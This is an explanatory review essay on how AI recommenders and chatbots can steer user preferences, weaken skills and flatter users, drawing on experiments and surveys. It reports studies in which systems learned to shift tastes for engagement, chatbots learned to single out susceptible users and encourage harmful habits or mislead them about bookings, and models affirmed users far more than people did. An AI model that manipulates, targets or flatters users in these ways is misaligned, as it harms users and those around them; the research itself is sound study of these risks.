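Immediate approval of a chatbot's answer is a reasonable guide to whether the answer was clear, had the right tone and dealt with the question. It is a bad guide to whether the user was right, and users have even given higher approval to conversations that risk disempowering them. Developers can check claims about sit-ups against the evidence, but they can't check in the same way whether Ruth should have rested that week in March. It would be better to ask her in June, when she knows how her training went, although the chatbot may have influenced her answer by then.

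## Can a system change what people want?

Clicks, like Ruth's answer in June, may partly reflect the system's own influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that someone who keeps choosing one kind of video may be acting on a taste she always had, one that earlier videos gave her, or a mixture of the two.

Few people doubt that what people see can affect what they want, and advertisers pay for that effect. The more worrying claim is that a system trained to get clicks or approval will tend to change people's wants without anyone intending it, because some wants lead people to click or approve more than others. Researchers have proved that this happens in simple mathematical models and observed it in simulations, but they have much less evidence from real people.

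### When it pays to change someone's tastes

To make the claim precise, let Ruth's preferences vary from one step to the next. Write θₜ for what she wants at step *t* and aₜ for what the app shows her. Her next preferences, θₜ₊₁, depend on both, with probabilities P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, aₜ). Each step brings a reward, such as a click, whose size depends on what she wants at that moment. Training over a horizon of *H* steps favours whatever way of choosing videos gives the highest expected total:

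total reward = Σ R(aₜ, θₜ), summed over *H* steps

Ruth's tastes at each step determine the reward for that step. So the total reward can rise because the app has found videos she likes, or because her tastes have changed and she now likes the videos it already had.

Ruth's tastes would have changed somewhat anyway, so identifying a shift the system induced also requires a comparison. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares how a person's preferences would probably change under the system with how they would probably change if the system did nothing. If the two differ, the system has influenced the person. If every highest-scoring strategy influences the person, the system has an incentive to do so.

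Suppose a user with stable tastes clicks at a rate of 0.5 per step. The app could steer her towards a new taste that is easier to serve, perhaps because there are more videos of that kind. She would click at a rate of only 0.3 for the first 10 steps, while her tastes were changing, and 0.9 after that. Once *H* is at least 10, the totals are:

leaving her alone: 0.5*H*

steering her: (0.3 × 10) + 0.9(*H* − 10) = 0.9*H* − 6

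The two click totals are equal at step 15, at 7.5 each, so steering brings more clicks only after that. A system trained to maximize clicks over 10 steps leaves her tastes alone, because steering would bring 3 clicks instead of 5. A system trained to maximize them over 50 steps changes her tastes, because steering would bring 39 clicks instead of 25. The two systems have the same goal and differ only in the number of steps their training covers.

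Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person who can switch from one set of preferences to another but can't switch back. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the switch, every highest-scoring strategy over a long enough horizon causes it, no matter how much reward is lost at first. The theorem doesn't establish whether real tastes behave this way or whether real training would find such a strategy.

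Short horizons also have dangers. Suppose clickbait raises the click rate to 0.7 for 5 steps, after which the user stops trusting the headlines and clicks at only 0.2. Clickbait then gets more total clicks than the ordinary feed over any horizon up to 8 steps, and fewer over longer ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

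Recommender systems have traditionally optimized for short-term results, but this may not protect users from slow steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an incentive to change users can exist but stay hidden from a system, for example because its training counts only the next click. A change elsewhere in the development process can then reveal that incentive to the system.

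The researchers tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program rewarded only for the current round shouldn't cooperate, and the basic versions almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Programs trained this way often cooperated, although each was still rewarded only for the current round.

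Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. By design, showing a story increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less. Selecting among copies of the recommender made its predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. They tried rotating the copies among different groups of readers so that no copy would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the game but not in the news test.

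Companies also select among versions of their products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared eight of them with a baseline in week-long tests on real users, and seven increased engagement. This looks much like the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied, although a week is a fairly short time. The chatbots also got much better at following instructions, so people may have talked to them more because the chatbots had improved, not because people's wants had changed.

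### Comparing a shift with a safe one

A company that wants to avoid steering what people want needs to predict a system's effect on their preferences before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates what each person wanted at each step and how those wants tended to change. The company can then test a new recommender on simulated users to see how their tastes change.

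Carroll and colleagues compare the result with preferences they consider fairly safe. One set is the preferences the person started with. Another is the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, the system gets extra reward for items the person would also have valued under these preferences. If the app leads Ruth to love videos she would have hated in January, its score falls.

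The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, with these average scores:

| Value of the items users chose, judged by | Short-sighted system | Far-sighted system | Far-sighted system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes a random feed would have given them | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

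The far-sighted system without a penalty did best when its choices were judged by users' tastes at the time, the standard most companies use. Its choices had a slightly negative value when judged by the tastes users started with. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to the safe ones.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the system would gain from steering users, and they wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an earlier simulation in which a standard learning algorithm also learned to shift users' tastes. Real people may resist more than simulated ones. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to protect their own preferences.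 If many people do this, steering will benefit the system less often.

A safe shift also isn't necessarily good. Ruth didn't want to run in January, and a random feed probably wouldn't have led her to the running group. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a budget that limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step. It notes that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of development, which makes sense because a fifteen-year-old's tastes change quickly anyway. A budget would slow a harmful change, but it limits only how far preferences move, so it would treat a new love of running the same as a new worry about one's stomach.

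### Which Ruth should the system please?

Choosing a baseline is hard partly because Ruth's preferences at different times conflict. In January she wants to manage the stairs, and by spring she wants a flat stomach. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences a system should serve and found that each can go wrong:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
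|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Ruth's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ruth's at the start | The system may hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them |
| Ruth's at each moment, but the system may not alter their course | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
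| Ruth's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait can still win |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the sets she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots is close to serving the preferences a person has after the interaction, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A persuasive answer can therefore change the standard they use to judge it.

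A system can also change people's preferences by serving the ones they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a system tied to people's past preferences will suit them less and less as they and society change.

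These examples show that each rule can fail, but not that it would fail often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should count. Ruth's friends, for instance, can support her through a change of heart without deciding whether what she wanted in January matters more than what she wanted in June.

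### Chatbots that learned whom to encourage

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by language models. In one set of conversations, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbots behaved well at first but learned to encourage the habit within a few rounds of training. Even when only 2% of users approved of this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else sensible advice.

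Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases but backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about whether it had made a booking, but learned to talk the user out of making one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes mixed success in training models not to manipulate.

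The experiment is better evidence that training can find people's weaknesses than that it changes their wants, since the susceptible users already wanted to do the harmful thing. Another set of conversations is closer to refraction, because the simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the trained chatbot left out the drawbacks and made them much more likely to go ahead. A short horizon didn't prevent the harm, since these conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Horizons of up to ten steps didn't make it much worse, perhaps because the training became unstable. Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users.

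In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win engagement from simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful. These figures measure what the models wrote, not whether audiences came to want more of it.

### What researchers have seen in people

The closest thing to a direct test in people is a study of AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth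 conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had used the warm versions ended the month wanting future AI companionship about 6 points more than those who had used the cold ones. Among 1,506 others who had only one conversation, the warm and cold groups showed no clear difference in this desire a month later.

People's desire for more companionship grew while the warm chatbots lost much of their appeal. If the chatbots had simply helped people discover something they enjoyed, we would expect enjoyment and desire to rise together. But the researchers set the level of warmth themselves, so the study doesn't show that training on approval would produce the same result. Some of the 6 points may also have come from cold chatbots putting people off, and participants reported their intentions, which may differ from what they did.

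Ordinary chatbots can also change people's priorities for a short time. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to give advice on real people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had talked to a chatbot then gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight relative to social ones. By the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

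*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot instructed to persuade 53 participants to judge certain acts more harshly or more leniently. On average, their judgments moved in the direction it pushed, and the change lasted two weeks. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to move the same way whenever people answer twice. Teng and colleagues say their checks ruled out this explanation. Still, the sample was small, and deliberate persuasion is different from a side effect of training for approval.

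In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They detected no case in which a user had actually made value judgements that weren't authentically their own. This is mildly reassuring, but a single conversation can't reveal a change that takes months, and people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably a lower bound.

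Evidence about feeds is also indirect. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments stopped, so using an app now probably makes people want it more later. In an experiment on X, users kept following accounts after researchers switched the algorithm off. Both findings suggest that using a platform has lasting effects, but neither shows that a system moved people towards tastes easier to serve. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people to short-sighted and far-sighted versions of a feed and measuring their tastes outside the app.

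### The case of the good teacher

Suppose a piano teacher takes on a boy who wants to play film themes. For ten weeks she gives him Bach, and he enjoys three pieces in ten. After that he enjoys nine in ten and has little interest in film themes. The numbers are the same as in the app example, with lessons in place of steps, so the formula gives the same result for her as for the app that steers its user. Carroll and colleagues accept this, noting that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable, and that influence may be the whole purpose of a tutor or therapist.

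One possible difference is that a teacher gives reasons. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes change through learning or reasoning from genuine value change, which leaves a person's preferences no better informed than before. The boy did learn something, because he can now hear a second melody he used to miss. But no argument could have made him love Bach. He had to hear and play a lot of his music, and the app also changed Ruth's tastes through repeated exposure.

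Consent seems a more useful test. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should study people's preferences about how their own preferences change. The boy, or at least his parents, wanted a teacher to develop his taste, whereas Ruth only wanted some workouts. The teacher can also explain her influence without making it less effective. She might tell the boy that he will probably find Bach dull until Easter and then be glad he kept going. The app's makers would struggle to be so open, since Ruth would probably object if she knew why the app was showing her flat stomachs. But small children can't judge such an explanation, and adults sometimes knowingly agree to influences that harm them.

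The teacher and the system also differ in what would make them change course. If the boy were still miserable after twenty weeks, or turned out to love jazz, a good teacher would change the plan even if the boy kept coming to lessons. A system trained only on engagement gets no signal to change its recommendations while engagement stays high. We can be glad if it leads someone to running, but it would have led her to self-loathing if that had kept her watching longer. Teachers have mixed motives too, and one who needs the fees may be slow to admit that a pupil should stop.

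Good teaching also leaves pupils better able to disagree with the teacher. A boy whose teacher introduces him to Bach might eventually find fault with her playing, or discover composers she never mentioned. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, so an AI system that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them even if it is meant to help. Taken strictly, this would rule out a lot of ordinary teaching, because a boy who has never heard Bach has no opinion of Bach for his teacher to respect. The view is more plausible if it requires only that he be able to reject Bach later.

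None of these tests is enough alone, but in clear cases they tend to give the same result. Ruth didn't ask for a new standard of beauty, the app would have kept promoting it however unhappy she became, and the app left her worse at judging the videos. A piano-teaching app could pass if it told pupils where the lessons were heading and its makers judged it by what pupils could play and enjoy without it. If the makers trained it to maximise practice time instead, the first month of lessons might be the same, but the makers would have much less reason to let a pupil finish.

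## Does help from AI make people lazier or less able?

Researchers have begun to test whether people who get help from AI can later do the task on their own, usually by taking the AI away and seeing how they manage.

Suppose Ruth's chatbot has planned her training for a year, and one Saturday it stops working and she doesn't train. If she could plan a session herself but is unwilling to make the effort, now that she is used to getting a plan in seconds, she has become lazier. If she tries to plan a run but has no idea how far to go, because she has forgotten or never learned, that is deskilling. If she is able and willing to plan a run but sees no point because the chatbot will probably be back by lunch, she is delegating sensibly, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that.

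Ruth's year with the chatbot is an example of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Writing a shopping list is another example. A shopper with a list buys the right things with less effort. If she leaves it at home, she does worse than usual because she never tried to memorise it, but nobody would call her lazy. Lists would do her lasting harm only if years of using them made her worse at remembering things she hadn't written down.

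A chatbot can take over more of a task than a list or a calculator can. A calculator does the sum, but the user has to know which sum to do. A chatbot can work that out too, so someone can finish a task without doing any of the reasoning that she would have learned from.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how well they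 did.

These are the average results for the final three problems in each experiment:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to keep only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI, which probably removed many weak performers from only one group. If everyone they dropped would have failed all three final problems,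 both groups would have solved about 55%, leaving no gap. That assumption is extreme, but it shows why the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this problem. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, removing 12% of one group and 13% of the other. People without AI also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, in case losing a panel was itself distracting. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could have been chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those in American college entrance tests, and the AI group solved clearly fewer and skipped clearly more.

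Skipped problems counted as wrong, so the two measures overlap. In the first experiment, 9 points of the AI group's 17-point shortfall came from extra skips and 8 from extra wrong answers. The split was about the same in the other two experiments. So people who had used AI seem to have tried a bit less and also done a bit worse when they tried.

Neither result shows that anyone lost a skill, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The AI group seems instead to have missed some practice. The people who worked alone had just practiced a good deal, and one of the final fraction problems was identical to one they had already worked on. Skipping is also hard to interpret, because it is a fairly reasonable way to save time for someone who is paid a flat fee and has nothing at stake.

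### People who asked for the answers

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers had solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications had solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the group without AI.

The experiment can't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe, though this may be true. The researchers chose at random who got the AI, but then let those people use it as they liked. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would probably have asked for answers and would also have skipped hard problems at the end, even without any help earlier. The groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but performance on three easy sums is weak evidence of who will persevere with difficult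 ones.

The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89% of the final fraction problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. Since both groups had worked alone, the 12% were probably keener or more able to begin with. People who asked for answers may have been less keen or less able to begin with, which could explain some of their poor results.

### Good practice scores, poor tests

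In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues describe a trial that randomly varied the kind of help given to nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group of students practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints instead of the answer.

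During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those with only textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took a test without AI. The GPT Base students did 17% worse than the textbook-only students, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. So the form of the help seems to matter, although we can't tell from the trial whether GPT Tutor's hints or the teachers' material made the difference. Less encouragingly, the GPT Tutor students gained little on the test, despite doing more than twice as well in practice.

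Adults can have the same trouble when they learn something new at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python programming library that was new to all of them. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This half was not significantly faster at the tasks, and scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to spot them.

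Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. Four people who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the figures are suggestive at most. But they raise the possibility that someone can hand over nearly all the work and still learn from it, provided she wants to. The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which is fairly realistic for many jobs but makes the study a poor test of what people do when they want to learn.

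In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people used AI by varying the points deducted for using it. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During the middle part of the experiment, one group had no help, while two other groups could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal where one object belonged. Each request lost one group 0.1 points and the other 0.18. The group with the 0.1-point deduction asked for help about twice as often as the other.

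When the three groups later worked without AI, they were equally accurate, but people who had had the cheaper help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. The paper's summary suggests a stronger effect because it emphasises that people who asked for help did worse later. But that compares people who chose to ask with people who didn't, and 33 of the 82 who could buy help never bought any. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of their time working alone before asking, while the number of requests made no clear difference after accounting for effort and initial ability. This is also only a correlation, because the study didn't assign people to different levels of effort, though it fits what happened to the programmers.

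Help from AI also makes it harder to tell what each person has learned. When Wu and colleagues used people's scores in the middle part to predict how they would do at the end, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and slightly too low for everyone else. A teacher who sees only assisted homework will probably overestimate what students have learned.

### Skills that people already had

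In most of these experiments, people failed to learn something. Evidence that AI can make people lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

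If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed every adenoma in about six more patients out of a hundred. But this was a simple before-and-after comparison, so the patients, the season or the mix of cases may also have changed.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The rates before and after were practically the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

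Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss could be real but temporary. Stopping may also have had no effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors, because the software never improved their results and they may not have relied on it much. The trial could also have missed a modest loss among the less experienced doctors, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

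Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested how well 67 people could tell real news items from fake ones in three sessions over four weeks. Each item was a headline with a picture. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

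A month-long study by Rani and colleagues gives fairly good evidence that talking to a chatbot taught people little about detecting misinformation, and weak evidence that it made them worse at it. The paper concludes that AI may weaken this ability in the long term. The best measure of a lasting change is how people did at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day. This fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The study also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, as the paper acknowledges. By the end of a third 40-minute session, people may have been bored and stopped looking closely.

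### What surveys and brain recordings add

People in the headline study judged their own progress poorly. About a quarter of them were sceptical at first that the AI was teaching them anything but grew more confident in it, although the group as a whole did not improve. This is one reason to give less weight to surveys that ask people how AI has affected their minds.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in surveys. Gerlich (2025) found that frequent users of AI tended to do worse on measures of critical thinking, and Lee and colleagues (2025) found that office workers reported less mental effort when they used it. As Liu and colleagues point out, evidence of this kind is largely correlational. AI use might weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard might also use AI more. We would also expect any useful tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental effort.

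It is hard to count the people who depend on AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on them. Yet these 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction. When the young people described dependence themselves, they mentioned constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and some felt that their abilities were declining. The questionnaires may measure the wrong thing, or people may use the word "dependent" loosely. Either way, the reported share of young people who depend on AI is heavily influenced by how the question is worded.

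Workers' accounts are mixed. Most software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning through AI was shallower, and one expected never to be as good as programmers who had grown up without it. But when Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and some had learned new skills while doing it. Both groups may be right about themselves, because a beginner who uses AI to avoid learning the basics is in a different position from an expert who uses it to try an unfamiliar field.

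In a widely reported 2025 study, Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, while people wrote essays. They found weaker connections between brain regions in people who used ChatGPT than in people who wrote unaided. The study had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. A bigger problem is that the recordings can't show whether someone who used ChatGPT could still write an essay a month later. We would expect her brain to be less busy while ChatGPT is writing her essay, so the weaker connections show only that she offloaded the work.

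### When AI help teaches

AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students that did not give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The scheme seems to have helped them manage their own learning.

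Such trials are easy to reconcile with Bastani's. In both cases, the software supplied an explanation or a question and left the student with something to do. But much of the favourable research is poor, so we can't assume that AI tutoring usually works. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reported on an audit of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, each of which pools the results of many studies. The audit found that all 39 were positive and that they had serious flaws. Such uniform results are suspicious because even good teaching methods sometimes fail in a trial. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, also described these meta-analyses as deeply flawed.

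*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a more careful review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 papers in November 2026 that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the hub's previous review in March. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that the hub had 1,686 papers to choose from, so about 3% qualified. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

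*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found that students did better work while they had AI, but that results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools with safeguards, such as tutors that reason step by step instead of giving the answer, looked more promising than general chatbots. Many of the studies it reviewed involved adults or lasted as little as 20 minutes, and none of the strong studies of students took place in American schools. The November review added five strong studies of students in American schools. This is still little evidence for decisions that affect millions of children, whether schools choose to use AI or not.

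### How long the effects last

Calling someone lazy usually means that she tends to avoid effort in many kinds of task and over a long time. Liu and colleagues measured how willing people were to try a few more problems of the same kind, minutes after they lost access to the AI. They say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

They suggest two ways the effect might grow. The first is that once people have seen a problem solved in seconds, solving one themselves feels slow, so they ask for help again and the next unaided problem feels even slower. The second is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on things they could have done. Both ideas are plausible, but if ten minutes of instant answers can change what feels slow, that change might also wear off after a morning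 without them.

The longer studies show some signs of recovery. The Norwegian doctors did as well after the software was removed as they had before it was introduced. In the headline study, people's accuracy fell less at the start of each session, after two weeks without the researchers' chatbot, than it did just after they had used it. Recovery seems to need a break, though. If someone asks a chatbot for help every hour of the working day, a temporary effect would start again each morning and be hard to tell from a permanent one.

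The longest records come from competitive programmers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that can't prevent AI use, from 2018 to 2025. Yao then checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that some people use AI to avoid practice while others use it to get more out of practice, and that mostly the second group reaches the supervised contests. Programmers with the same online record can have very different skills. But Yao couldn't observe how the same person would have developed without AI, and people who enter programming contests are unusually willing to work at hard problems.

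The experiments suggest that people often learn less from a task when AI supplies the answers, and that they may be less inclined to persist with the next one. If Aristotle was right that habits form character, years of this could make someone lazier in general, but no experiment has lasted nearly long enough to test that. Persistence in one activity may also have little to do with persistence in another, so someone who gives up easily on spreadsheets might still get up four times a night for a crying child.

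### When a lost skill matters

People can do without some skills, as most drivers do without knowing how to repair an engine, but they still need to notice when a tool has gone wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had AI did worse than those without it, and it is worrying that the gap was largest in finding errors. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do a whole job unprompted, because the user doesn't have to think about what to ask. Better AI will make errors rarer, but that only partly solves the problem, because people who rarely see errors get very little practice at catching them.

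Some skills also matter because others depend on them. Hardly any adult needs to divide fractions by hand, but a child who can't do it will struggle with algebra. The same answer from a chatbot could therefore help an accountant but harm a ten-year-old. An adult who delegates a skill she already has can at least judge what she is giving up, but a child who never learned it can't, and her teachers may not notice the gap for years if her homework is always right.

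As with Tom's letters, whether losing a skill that nobody needs is bad in itself depends on what makes a life go well. Ruth can no longer plan a week's training, but the running group will tell her what to do on Saturday, so even someone who values using judgement for its own sake should probably count this as a small loss.

When someone loses a skill by relying on AI, the harm often falls on other people. If a doctor gets worse at finding adenomas, patients suffer, though they didn't choose the software. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, so a hospital could reasonably require its doctors to do some colonoscopies unaided each month and check how many growths they find. The principle gives nobody the right to make Tom practise writing letters, because any decline in his prose from letting a chatbot write to the gas company harms only him.

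## What do agreeable and companionable chatbots do to conduct and relationships?

Ruth's husband didn't choose her chatbot, but what it tells her affects him too. If she is slower to apologise because it agreed with her in their quarrel about the children, he bears much of the harm. He may also be worse off if she starts taking her troubles to the chatbot instead of to him.

Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly since 2025. The evidence about quarrels is stronger than the evidence about companionship, because it is much easier to run an experiment on one conversation than on a year of conversations.

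### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done. The team, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, published the study in the journal Science. They used three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for advice on personal matters, each with a reply from a columnist or a Reddit user.
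- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the writer.
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

The models approved of the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and of the action described in 47% of the harmful statements. The best-known result is that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely". Read that way, if people approved in 39 of 100 cases, the models would approve in 58.

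An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts for each model. On requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%. The headline figure is therefore a gap in percentage points, about 48 for these requests. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often as people.

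But those percentages exclude 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. The researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved, because human checkers often disagreed about which of the others were neutral and which hinted at approval. Across all replies, the models clearly approved in about 25% of cases on average, and people in about 12%. The models' main fault was that they hardly ever objected. No model clearly disapproved in more than about 7% of cases, while people did so in 19%.

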